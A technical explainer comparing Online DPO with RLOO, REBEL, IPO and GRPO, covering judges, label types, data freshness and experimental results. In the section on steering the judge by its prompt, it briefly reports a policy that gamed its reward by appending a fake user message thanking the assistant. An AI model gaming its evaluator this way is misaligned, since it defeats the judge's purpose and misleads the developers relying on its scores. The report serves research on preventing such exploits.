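Guo and colleagues differentiate only the log-ratios. They place a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a value as a constant, on both the sampling and the judging. The full gradient of the expected loss would have another term, which follows from the same identity as REINFORCE:

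∇E[loss] = E[ ∇loss ] + E[ loss · ( ∇log π(y_1|x) + ∇log π(y_2|x) ) ]

Online DPO keeps the first term on the right and drops the second. The second term uses the loss as a penalty for generating the pair, so gradient descent on it would make responses in high-loss pairs less likely and responses in low-loss pairs more likely.

Suppose the judge's labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for some reward and the policy has already reached the optimum π*. The first term then averages to zero, so it leaves the policy where it is. But some pairs still have a higher loss than others. A pair with equal rewards has a loss of 0.693, because its label is a coin toss, while a pair whose rewards differ by 3 has an average loss of only 0.19. The second term would therefore push the policy away from the optimum and towards pairs that are easy to compare, such as one good response and one terrible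 one.

Omitting the second term also avoids noise, because that term is a REINFORCE estimate and would need its own baseline. But without it, Online DPO doesn't do gradient descent on the expected loss over its own responses. Each step lowers the loss on the current pairs, and then the distribution of pairs changes.

For the same reason, the loss is a poor measure of progress. As the policy improves, it may produce two good responses that are harder to tell apart, which can keep the loss high. Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, the documentation page for TRL's implementation, instead recommends tracking the external reward minus the KL penalty, which should keep rising if training works.

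### Where the labels come from

A language model judge needs no training on preferences for the task, and it can be a stronger model than the policy. Guo and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L's choices agreed with human ones 73% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 70% on harmlessness. People often disagree with each other on such comparisons too, so 100% agreement isn't a realistic target.

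Larger judges produced better policies. In their summarisation test, Guo and colleagues trained the same starting model separately with each of three judges, then had another model, Gemini Pro, compare each trained policy's summaries with the starting model's. The trained policy's win rate was 82% with PaLM 2-XS as the judge, 87% with PaLM 2-S and 95% with PaLM 2-L. Human raters gave the policy trained with the smallest judge 3.41 out of 5 and the one trained with the largest 3.95.

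A judge can be smaller than the policy and still improve it. With PaLM 2-S as the policy and PaLM 2-XS as the judge, the trained model beat its starting point on helpfulness 77% of the time, compared with 92% for the large judge. Guo and colleagues say a smaller judge works because choosing the better of two responses is easier than writing a good one.

A reward model usually takes less compute to run than a pairwise judge. It scores each response separately, so eight responses need eight evaluations, while a judge that compares every pair in both orders needs 56. However, the reward model has to be trained first, and its scores may be unreliable on responses unlike its training data.

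Guo and colleagues tested this by training another Online DPO model with the reward model from their AI feedback baseline, which ultimately learned from PaLM 2-L's preferences. This new model won less than 30% of comparisons against the model trained with PaLM 2-L as a live judge, probably because the reward model had learned an imperfect copy of the judge's preferences from older responses. However, Gemini Pro decided the winners using the same kind of prompt as the live judge, which may have favoured the model trained with that judge. The test also used only one reward model, from early 2024, so it doesn't show that live judges are better in general.

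A verifier, such as a maths checker, gives labels that don't depend on taste, but many samples yield no usable pair, which requires one correct and one incorrect response. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, two responses form such a pair only 18% of the time. With eight responses, the chance of having at least one of each rises to 57%.

Deterministic labels also change the effect of β. The derivation assumes that the worse response sometimes wins. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the better response is preferred 73% of the time under Bradley–Terry labels, and the average loss is lowest when the margin is 1. With β = 0.1, the log-ratios differ by 10 at that margin, which is the solution to the KL-penalised objective. With a verifier, the correct answer is always preferred. The weight is still 0.27 at a margin of 1, and no finite margin makes it zero, so how far the policy moves from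 the reference model depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β. The same applies to a reward model if the developer always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred.

Some preferences don't fit any reward. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Rafailov and colleagues mention that when there are no absolute rewards, the target in theoretical work on learning from comparisons is a policy whose expected win rate against any other policy is at least 50%. DPO doesn't optimize for this target, although it can still train on labels that contain cycles.

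People could also label fresh pairs in real time, but they would have to label a great many. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. A company with many users might collect that many labels, but a single user who wants a personal model could not.

### Steering the judge by its prompt

Changing the goal of training usually means collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. A developer who uses a language model as the judge can edit its prompt instead. Guo and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness task by training three policies, changing only the judge's instructions.

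One judge looked for helpful and honest responses. Another had the same instructions plus a tie-breaking rule, that the shorter response should win when two are of similar quality. The instructions for the last one made brevity part of the goal itself and asked for help "in the shortest way". Human raters then scored the responses from 1 to 5:

| Judge's instructions | Average length in tokens | Human quality score |
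|---|---|---|
| Helpful | About 120 | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | About 90 | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | About 40 | 3.26 |
| Starting model, for comparison | – | 3.19 |

The prompt clearly controlled length, but the shortest responses scored only 0.07 above the starting model, which is too little to count as a real improvement without an estimate of the error. Some loss of quality is to be expected, since a 40-token answer has less room for useful detail. Length is also easy to control this way, because a judge can recognise a shorter response almost without reading it. We can't tell from this experiment whether a prompt could steer a model just as well towards something subtler, such as impartiality, though Guo and colleagues expect the approach to extend to such goals.

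Guo and colleagues also used the judge's prompt to fix an exploit. In early experiments, the policy learned to add a message, written as the user, thanking the assistant for its help. The judge evidently rewarded this. They added a sentence telling the judge to count such responses as unhelpful, which stopped the behaviour. Editing the prompt is much quicker than collecting new comparisons, but someone still had to read the responses and notice the problem.

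### Choosing a pair from more than two responses

Guo and colleagues sample two responses per prompt, so only one pair is possible. With more responses, a developer needs a rule for choosing which two to pair. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

This rule makes the label more reliable. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two random responses differ by 1.13 on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.85. If the reward model matches human preferences, people would agree with the label about 76% of the time at the smaller gap and 95% at the larger one.

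Training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses wastes the other six. It also tends to select responses that the reward model has misjudged. If the reward model overrates long responses, the top response of eight is especially likely to be a long one that doesn't deserve its score. When the reward model has such flaws, the 95% figure overstates how reliable the labels are, and sampling more responses can make the problem worse.

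A verifier doesn't rank correct answers against each other, or incorrect ones, so Lanchantin and colleagues drew one of each at random. Three correct and five incorrect responses make 15 possible pairs, and using only one pair per problem keeps problems with many possible pairs from dominating the batch. The random draw also matters because if a developer always paired the shortest correct answer with the longest incorrect one, the policy would learn to be brief as well as correct.

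### Iterative DPO and self-rewarding training

Iterative DPO works in rounds. In each round, the current model generates responses to a large set of prompts, a scorer labels them, and DPO trains on the whole set. With 10,000 prompts and batches of 128, one pass takes about 78 updates, so by the end of a round the model is training on responses generated nearly 78 updates earlier, whereas Online DPO always trains on fresh ones. The version of iterative DPO that Guo and colleagues discuss also relies on a reward model, while their method can use any language model as the judge.

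If a developer replaces the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round, the KL penalty penalizes distance from that policy instead of from the original model. Two rounds that each reach the optimum for the same reward r and β multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, which gives the same result as one round with half the β.

In self-rewarding training, the policy labels its own responses, so no separate judge is needed. Guo and colleagues see promise in the idea because judging and writing are distinct tasks, but they note that the judge must then have the same size and architecture as the policy. Their result with PaLM 2-XS shows that a judge of the policy's own size can help, although that judge was a separate model that did not change during training. In self-rewarding training, the judge changes with every update of the policy, so a mistaken preference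 could reinforce itself.

### The current TRL trainer

TRL still includes an Online DPO trainer, but as an experimental feature whose interface may change between versions. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the library's first stable major version in March, lists DPO, RLOO and GRPO among its stable trainers, but not Online DPO. Hugging Face decides which methods to promote by weighing how much people use them against how much work they take to maintain, so the experimental label is weak evidence of how well Online DPO trains a model.

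The trainer has also moved away from the judge that gave the original method its name. An older version of Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* page describes using either a pairwise judge or reward functions, and uses a judge in its main example. The page for version 1.3 lists only reward functions, which can be reward models or custom code. Developers can still write a function that has a language model grade each response, but there is no longer a separate setting for pairwise judging. Hugging Face wrote in March that its general interface for judges "was never really used" and remained in the library mostly as legacy code.

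The default settings are close to those of the 2024 experiments, with β = 0.1, a temperature of 0.9 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Developers can set a different β for each epoch (pass through the data). By default, responses can have at most 64 new tokens, which is enough for a one-sentence summary but not for most maths solutions. An optional penalty lowers the score of a response that reaches the limit without finishing.

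To check the implementation, Hugging Face trained models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, to summarise forum posts, using labels from a reward model. GPT-4o mini compared 1,000 summaries from each model with ones written by people. Online DPO raised the win rate from 33% to 63% for the 1-billion-parameter model, and from 42% to 74% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Examples* page still includes a script that uses the experimental trainer on maths problems with images.

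## How closely are the two updates related?

When the model writes two responses to a prompt, RLOO and Online DPO update it in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update.

Let y_1 and y_2 be the responses, with rewards r_1 > r_2, and let g_1 and g_2 be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small step along g_1 − g_2 makes y_1 more likely relative to y_2. Let h be the log-ratio of y_1 minus the log-ratio of y_2, so that βh is the margin in the DPO loss.

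### One direction, two weights

With two samples, RLOO uses each response's reward as the baseline for the other. The advantages are R_1 − R_2 and R_2 − R_1, and the gradient estimate is

½ · [ (R_1 − R_2) · g_1 + (R_2 − R_1) · g_2 ] = ½ · (R_1 − R_2) · (g_1 − g_2)

Each R includes the KL penalty, so R_1 − R_2 equals (r_1 − r_2) − βh. This gives

RLOO step = ½ · [ (r_1 − r_2) − βh ] · (g_1 − g_2)

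Online DPO's step depends on the label. Suppose the label follows the Bradley–Terry model, so y_1 wins with probability p = σ(r_1 − r_2). If y_1 wins, the step is β · σ(−βh) · (g_1 − g_2). If y_2 wins, it is −β · σ(βh) · (g_1 − g_2). The average is

β · [ p · σ(−βh) − (1 − p) · σ(βh) ] · (g_1 − g_2)

Because σ(−βh) = 1 − σ(βh), the bracket reduces to p − σ(βh), and

average Online DPO step = β · [ σ(r_1 − r_2) − σ(βh) ] · (g_1 − g_2)

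Both weights are positive when the margin is smaller than the reward gap, zero when the two are equal, and negative when the margin is larger. The margin equals the reward gap for every pair only if β times each log-ratio equals the reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The policy that meets this condition is π*, the solution to the KL-penalised objective, so neither method changes the policy once it reaches π*.

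*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves the Online DPO half of this claim for a finite set of responses and Bradley–Terry preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the DPO loss has exactly one optimum for any fixed sampling distribution that gives every response some probability. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, that optimum is π* for every such distribution. For other preferences, it generally has no formula and can depend on which pairs the model samples.

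The second response serves as a baseline in both methods, since each update depends on the rewards only through their difference. Both methods also train on the second response instead of using it only for comparison. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which this lowers the variance of the gradient. Training on both responses never raises the variance, because the average of two equally noisy estimates is no noisier than either one.

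### Small and large reward gaps

The slope of σ is ¼ near zero, so for small gaps and margins the average Online DPO step is about β/4 · [ (r_1 − r_2) − βh ] · (g_1 − g_2). This is RLOO's step multiplied by β/2. Changing the learning rate can cancel this constant factor, so the two methods are nearly the same on average in this range.

They separate as the gap grows. This table gives the weight on g_1 − g_2 with β = 0.1. The last column assumes hard labels, meaning that the higher-scoring response always wins:

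| Reward gap | Margin | RLOO | Online DPO, sampled labels (average) | Online DPO, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.015 | 0.012 |

At the start of training, when the margin is zero, raising the reward gap from 0.2 to 10 multiplies RLOO's weight by 50 and Online DPO's by 10. RLOO's weight has no upper limit, while Online DPO's cannot exceed β. If a reward model scores one response 100 points too high, RLOO therefore takes a very large step where Online DPO would take one of ordinary size.

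The fourth row shows the drawback of that protection. Halfway to the target margin, RLOO's update is still half as strong as at the start, while Online DPO's is only about 1% as strong. In theory both methods end at the same policy, but training may end before Online DPO gets through the second half.

How much the size of the reward gap matters depends on what the reward means. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 5 means that people prefer the better response 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 10 means 99.995%. Human comparisons contain almost no information about that difference, so ignoring it loses little. The size matters more in a hand-designed reward such as Butt and colleagues' maths reward, which gives 100, 10 or 0 points and so deliberately sets gaps of 90 and 10. RLOO starts by weighting pairs with these gaps nine to one, while Online DPO weights them equally.

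The weights also affect where training ends if the network cannot represent π* exactly. Suppose a single parameter sets the margin on two prompts that are alike except that one has a reward gap of 10 and the other a gap of 1. RLOO settles at the average, 5.5. Online DPO settles where σ(βh) is the average of σ(10) and σ(1), which is a margin of about 1.9. Real networks share parameters across millions of prompts, so the two methods could settle on different compromises even with perfect Bradley–Terry labels.

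### Sampled labels and hard labels

Most implementations of Online DPO use hard labels, including those of Guo and colleagues and of Lanchantin and colleagues. Hard labels set p to 1 in the formula, so the weight becomes β · σ(−βh), which never reaches zero. In the last row of the table, RLOO and sampled-label DPO push the policy back towards its target, while hard-label DPO keeps pushing it away.

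If the labels are drawn from σ(c · (r_1 − r_2)), where a larger c makes the judge more decisive, the optimal margin is c times the reward gap, just as if the developer had divided β by c. Hard labels are the limit as c goes to infinity, so they correspond to having no KL penalty, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

The policy approaches that limit more and more slowly. For example, when β = 1 and two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the weight falls to 0.01 by the time the better response has a probability of 99%. Only 2% of sampled pairs then contain both responses, so the drift becomes very slow, though it never reverses. The growing margins can also cause problems.

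Calandriello and colleagues avoid the problem by using the preference probability p directly. They minimise p times the loss with y_1 as the winner plus (1 − p) times the loss with y_2 as the winner. The gradient equals the average step derived above, without the noise of drawing a label. That noise can be large. For a reward gap of 0.2 at the start of training, single labels give weights of +0.05 or −0.05, while the average is only 0.005. However, p must match how often people would prefer y_1, and a language model judge that puts 99% on one answer token may just be overconfident.

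### More than two responses

With k responses, RLOO's advantage A_i is the average of R_i − R_j over the other responses. Substituting this into the gradient estimate and collecting the terms for each pair gives

(1/k) · Σ_i A_i · g_i = average over all pairs of ½ · (R_i − R_j) · (g_i − g_j)

RLOO with k samples is the two-sample version averaged over every pair of samples. With eight responses, it averages over 28 pairs but computes only eight gradients.

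Online DPO usually trains on one of those 28 pairs, which saves computation because the training step processes two responses instead of eight. A developer could use every pair with the same loss. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, choosing the best and worst responses doesn't change the optimum, because the average step at π* is zero for each pair separately.

### Fitting reward gaps by squared error

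RLOO's weight is the difference between a reward gap and a margin, which looks like the error of a regression. Gradient descent on the squared error

[ (r_1 − r_2) − βh ]²

gives the step 2β · [ (r_1 − r_2) − βh ] · (g_1 − g_2). Apart from the constant, this is RLOO with two samples. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, derived this loss and showed that it also works on stored responses.

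The usual proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged relies on the average of ∇log π being zero, which holds only for responses that the policy itself has just sampled. On stored responses, most baselines change the average update. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that if the baseline is the reward of another stored response, the loss has π* as its only optimum, provided that the stored responses and the reference model cover the same set of possible responses. This is because the regression error is zero for every pair only if each margin equals its reward gap. Real datasets contain only a handful of responses per prompt, so they fall far short of the coverage condition.

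They illustrated the result with a toy problem with three options, whose rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. The worst option made up 70% of one side of the stored pairs and 90% of the other. The contrastive loss found the optimal policy. Policy gradient without a baseline ended up worse than it began, because every reward was positive and most updates reinforced the worst option. Subtracting the policy's exact expected reward as a baseline helped, but training still settled on the wrong policy.

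Flet-Berliac and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama2-7B on stored pairs of forum summaries, using the same reward model for training and evaluation. The contrastive loss reached a higher reward than DPO, which came last. They had expected DPO to optimise the same reward eventually, reasoning that its labels followed Bradley–Terry. But the labels were hard, with the higher-scoring summary always winning, and in theory DPO has no finite optimum with such labels. The experiment does suggest that reward gaps contain useful information that is lost in the labels. It used no fresh responses, so it doesn't test RLOO against Online DPO.

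Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use nearly the same regression in rounds. In each round, the current policy π_t generates pairs, and training minimises

[ (r_1 − r_2) − h_t/η ]²

where h_t is measured relative to π_t instead of the original reference model, and 1/η plays the role of β. On the first gradient step of a round, h_t is zero and the update is RLOO without a KL penalty. Later steps on the same pairs shrink as the policy fits the reward gaps, which limits how far a reused batch can move it without PPO's clipping.

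Gao and colleagues also connect REBEL to older algorithms. If the policy fits every reward gap exactly, each round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η · r) and rescales, an update known as mirror descent. If REBEL instead takes a single step of Gauss–Newton, a standard method for least squares, the update is RLOO's two-sample gradient multiplied by an inverse Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's distribution, so multiplying by its inverse evens out how much steps in different directions change the policy. Their code uses an ordinary optimiser, AdamW, so the Gauss–Newton result describes an idealised version of what they ran.

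Their main theorem assumes only that the average squared error on the training distribution is at most ε in each of T rounds. One of the resulting policies then has an average reward within roughly √(1/T) + √(C · ε) of any comparison policy's. C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies the second response of each pair. For text, C can be very large. If the comparison policy makes each token of one 60-token response 10% more likely than that distribution does, C is at least 300.

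Their experiments include a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of loss. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, changing REBEL's squared error to the DPO loss with labels from the reward difference. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each model with human ones:

| Model size | DPO loss on generated pairs | REBEL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 47.2% | 55.1% | 51.7% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.1% | 70.2% | 67.4% |

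REBEL's advantage of seven to eight points over the DPO loss is probably real, since the standard deviations across three seeds were below 1.5 points. However, REBEL's policies also moved slightly further from the starting model. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL reached 78.1%, against 74.2% for RLOO with two samples and 77.9% with four. The comparison with RLOO is much weaker because Gao and colleagues copied the RLOO figures from Ahmadian and colleagues.

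In another test, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REBEL and with DPO on the same pairs, the best and worst of five responses. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%. They attribute REBEL's lead to the finer information in the reward gap. However, the unadjusted win rates were 41.8% and 41.6%, and scores on two other chat benchmarks were just as close.

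### Online IPO

IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) was Azar and colleagues' answer to DPO's tendency to move too far from the reference model. For a preferred response y_1, its loss is

[ h − 1/(2β) ]²

so it aims for a fixed log-ratio gap instead of an ever larger one. Calandriello and colleagues apply it to pairs that the current policy has just generated. If y_1 wins with probability p, the average step works out as

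(2/β) · [ (p − ½) − βh ] · (g_1 − g_2)

Apart from a constant, this is RLOO's step with p − ½ in place of the reward gap. Flet-Berliac and colleagues found the same link in the opposite direction, showing that their loss becomes IPO when the winner gets a reward of ¼ and the loser gets −¼.

Replacing the reward gap with p − ½ changes the optimum. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with p = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the optimal log-ratio gap is about 29 for online DPO with sampled labels and 4.5 for online IPO. A gap of 4.5 gives the better response a probability of 98.9%. With hard labels, the optimal gap rises only to 5 for IPO but becomes infinite for DPO.

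Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO has the same average update as self-play in a game where two policies each try to write the preferred response and each has a KL penalty. Its fixed point is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing. The result doesn't assume a Bradley–Terry model, so it also holds for judges whose preferences form a cycle. Online DPO's fixed point is generally not this equilibrium. When only two responses are possible, the two methods have the same fixed point only if the judge is indifferent between the responses.

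They tested the methods on news summaries, using a policy with 770 million parameters and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat Online DPO in 61% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and Online DPO beat a KL-regularised policy gradient in 73%. The policy gradient update they give has no leave-one-out baseline, so the second result is not evidence against RLOO. They also chose the best checkpoint of every other method by its win rate against this same fixed policy gradient model.

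IPO's advantage is hard to attribute to its different optimum, because tuning had already brought the two methods' targets close together. The best settings found were β = 5 for DPO and β = 1 for IPO. For a pair in which one response is preferred with probability p = 0.73, these settings imply target log-ratio gaps of 0.20 for DPO and 0.23 for IPO. At p = 0.95, the gaps are 0.59 and 0.45. The advantage may come more from how each method approaches its target, or from chance in a test on a single task.

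### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

With right-or-wrong rewards, methods that average over a group also reduce to a comparison between winners and losers. Let q be the share of correct responses in a group of k, and let ḡ₊ and ḡ₋ be the average gradients of the correct and incorrect ones. Ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and GRPO's division by response length, we get

RLOO step = k/(k − 1) · q(1 − q) · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

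GRPO step = √( q(1 − q) ) · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

In *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) build on the GRPO formula to prove that GRPO and DPO both have contrastive losses, which they define as losses whose gradient raises the probability of positive examples and lowers that of negative ones. The proof assumes binary rewards, and they leave out the KL term because they regard it as a side issue.

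The definition covers nearly everything in this section. The KL term determines where training stops. On a mixed pair, with one correct response and one incorrect, GRPO with two samples has a constant weight of ½. DPO's weight starts at β/2, which differs only by the constant factor β, but it falls as the margin grows and is down by about three quarters at a margin of 2.

GRPO with two samples is much closer to RLOO. If one response is correct and the other incorrect, their advantages are +1 and −1. Otherwise both are 0, exactly as in RLOO with k = 2. Wu and colleagues show that, averaged over many groups, a correct response gets an advantage of 1 − q and an incorrect one −q, where q is now the true success rate. Large groups give the same values divided by √(q(1 − q)). In their account, groups help more by supplying contrasts than by estimating the baseline accurately. They prove that subtracting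 ḡ₋ reduces noise if the gradients of correct and incorrect responses are sufficiently correlated, which means a correlation of at least 0.5 when the variances are equal. They argue that the two gradients are correlated because the same model writes both responses to the same prompt.

Their experiments compare GRPO with 2 and with 16 samples per group on maths problems. Groups of 2 reached 98.1% of the larger groups' average score with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. That percentage overstates how much of the improvement they achieved, because the scores include what the models could do before training. On the MATH-500 benchmark, DS-1.5B rose from 65.1% to 74.4% with groups of 2 and to 76.0% with groups of 16, so the smaller groups achieved 85% of the gain. On harder problems from the 2025 AIME competition, they achieved 54% of it. These are still good results for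 an eighth of the samples, and they suggest that RLOO's smallest group is more useful than its noisy baseline would imply, though they don't show how DPO would have performed.

Other papers have reached similar formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO's objective as a weighted contrastive loss on samples from the previous policy. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to whole sequences of actions by an AI agent. Its theorem states that, with binary rewards and no clipping, the GRPO and DPO gradients are both averages of the same pairwise differences and differ only in their positive weights. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction for a single pair, but they can point in different directions over a batch because the weights determine how much each pair counts.

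## How fresh must the responses be?

Fully online training is slow because it has to pause after every update while the new model writes its next responses. A developer could avoid the pauses by training on older responses. In theory this shouldn't harm DPO, because under Bradley–Terry preferences its optimum is the same whichever model wrote the pairs, provided every response has some chance of appearing. In practice, training on responses fixed in advance gives clearly worse models, but responses only a few updates old work almost as well as new ones.

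### What human raters preferred

Guo and colleagues trained offline DPO on the human preferences in their three datasets, and Online DPO on the same prompts with PaLM 2-L as the judge. They picked the best version of each model and asked human raters to compare the two. On summaries, they repeated the test with IPO and with SLiC, a loss that ignores a pair once its margin reaches 1:

| Loss and task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality, online and offline |
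|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

Offline DPO also overfitted. On summaries, its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while Online DPO's kept rising. This drop doesn't explain the gap in the table, because the table compares the best version of each model.

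Raters then chose among summaries from four models. They preferred Online DPO's 58% of the time and offline DPO's 7%, and declared a tie 26% of the time. The other two models were trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. Raters preferred summaries from one of them 6% of the time when the reward model had learned from human preferences, and from the other 3% of the time when it had learned from PaLM 2-L's preferences. Both also trained on their own fresh responses, so freshness can't be the whole reason for Online DPO's lead.

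Length doesn't fully explain Online DPO's advantage either. Its summaries were longer, and people often favour long answers, but when Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length, Online DPO's still had the highest quality scores in each group.

### Fresh responses or a different labeller?

The online model learned from its own responses, labelled by a large language model, while the offline model learned from stored responses labelled by people. Tests with smaller language models as labellers suggest that the choice of labeller mattered a great deal. On summaries judged by Gemini Pro, Online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L labelled the training responses, 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. Human raters found the PaLM 2-XS version about equal to offline DPO.

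A tie under those conditions could still favour fresh responses if PaLM 2-XS is a much worse labeller than a person. On helpfulness, a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with PaLM 2-XS as the judge beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons. A control would be to run offline DPO on the stored pairs with new labels from PaLM 2-L. Without it, we can't say how much of the 63.7% to 7.7% result comes from the fresh responses rather than the labels.

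### The same preferences, online and offline

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in labellers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons and treated its preferences as the truth. They then used it to relabel the stored pairs for four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots.

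Tang and colleagues trained the offline policy directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh responses. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss. The online policy's training therefore used no more information about the golden model's preferences than the offline policy's, and that information came through an imperfect labeller.

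The golden model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed reference policy. The online policies still had a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, and generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two tasks. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but only one setting online.

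### Replaying the online data in a different order

One explanation is that online training sees more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps). Training a new copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again.

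The shuffled data contain the same prompts, responses and labels, but on most tasks they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training. After shuffling, the model may have to compare responses early in training that only the final policy would write, and responses near the end that it stopped writing long ago. The shuffled run came close to the online one only on the Chatbot Arena data.

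When Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs a little, performance held steady, but it fell considerably as they shuffled them more. So each pair has to come from roughly the right stage of training, but it doesn't have to come from the latest update.

### Better responses are not enough

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because the stored responses are too poor to learn from. They had a policy that had finished online training write both responses in every pair, and the golden model labelled them. Offline training on these much better responses improved the starting model only slightly, and the win rate stayed low.

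The likely reason is that the pairs contain nothing the starting model would normally write. They show which of two excellent summaries is better, but not whether either is better than the mediocre summaries the model currently produces. In theory, minimizing the loss should still produce the right policy, but only if the data cover every possible response, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails.

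Two more datasets fit this account. In the first, each pair has one response from the starting model and one from an online policy at step 800. In the second, the responses come from the policies at steps 800 and 4,000. Both datasets pair a weaker model with a clearly stronger one, but offline training did better on the first, whose responses are worse on average and closer to what the starting model writes. The original stored pairs also worked fairly well, probably because supervised fine-tuning had already taught the starting model to imitate them.

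### Ranking responses and writing them

Any policy trained with one of these losses can also rank responses by comparing their log-ratios. The policies trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while those trained online ranked slightly under 50% correctly, no better than chance. The online policies still wrote better responses. Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a policy ranked the stored pairs and the quality of its responses.

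Offline training can improve the policy's ranking of responses by making the preferred response less probable and the rejected one even less probable, and that is mostly what happened. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell in every run, and it fell furthest in offline training. The probability taken from both responses must go to other responses, and the stored pairs don't control which ones. In online training, if it goes to bad responses, the policy will soon generate some of them and the judge will mark them down.

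None of the policies, including those trained online, could rank pairs of their own fresh responses significantly better than chance. An optimal policy should rank them well, because its log-ratios would reflect how good each response is. Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal. The theorem about DPO's optimum is therefore a weak guide to real training runs, which end long before the policy reaches that optimum. In practice, the result depends on the path the updates take, which fresh responses change.

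### Other losses and larger models

Tang and colleagues also tried Best-of-2, which raises the probability of the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Online training still beat offline training on all but the Chatbot Arena data, but this time training on the shuffled pairs worked as well as training online. Apparently, the right responses only had to be somewhere in the dataset. This fits with the previous result, since Best-of-2 doesn't push down rejected responses.

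The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew larger. Between 770 million and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and shuffled data shrank much faster on two of the three tasks tested, so a large model may tolerate badly ordered data better than these small ones. The evidence is thin, because Tang and colleagues had to use smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger models. They also did not test policy gradient methods such as RLOO, and their models produced at most 128 tokens.

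### Refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 updates

Between the extremes, Lanchantin and colleagues varied only how often they refreshed the model that generated the responses. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same maths checker or reward model scored the responses in every run of a kind. They trained separate models for maths and for everyday requests. The maths scores below are the average accuracy over 50 attempts at each problem, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-adjusted win rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

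| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of Online DPO's gain on MATH-500, 44% on NuminaMath and 46% on AlpacaEval. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates recovered all of the missing gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of it on NuminaMath. At that setting, the average training response comes from a model about 50 updates old.

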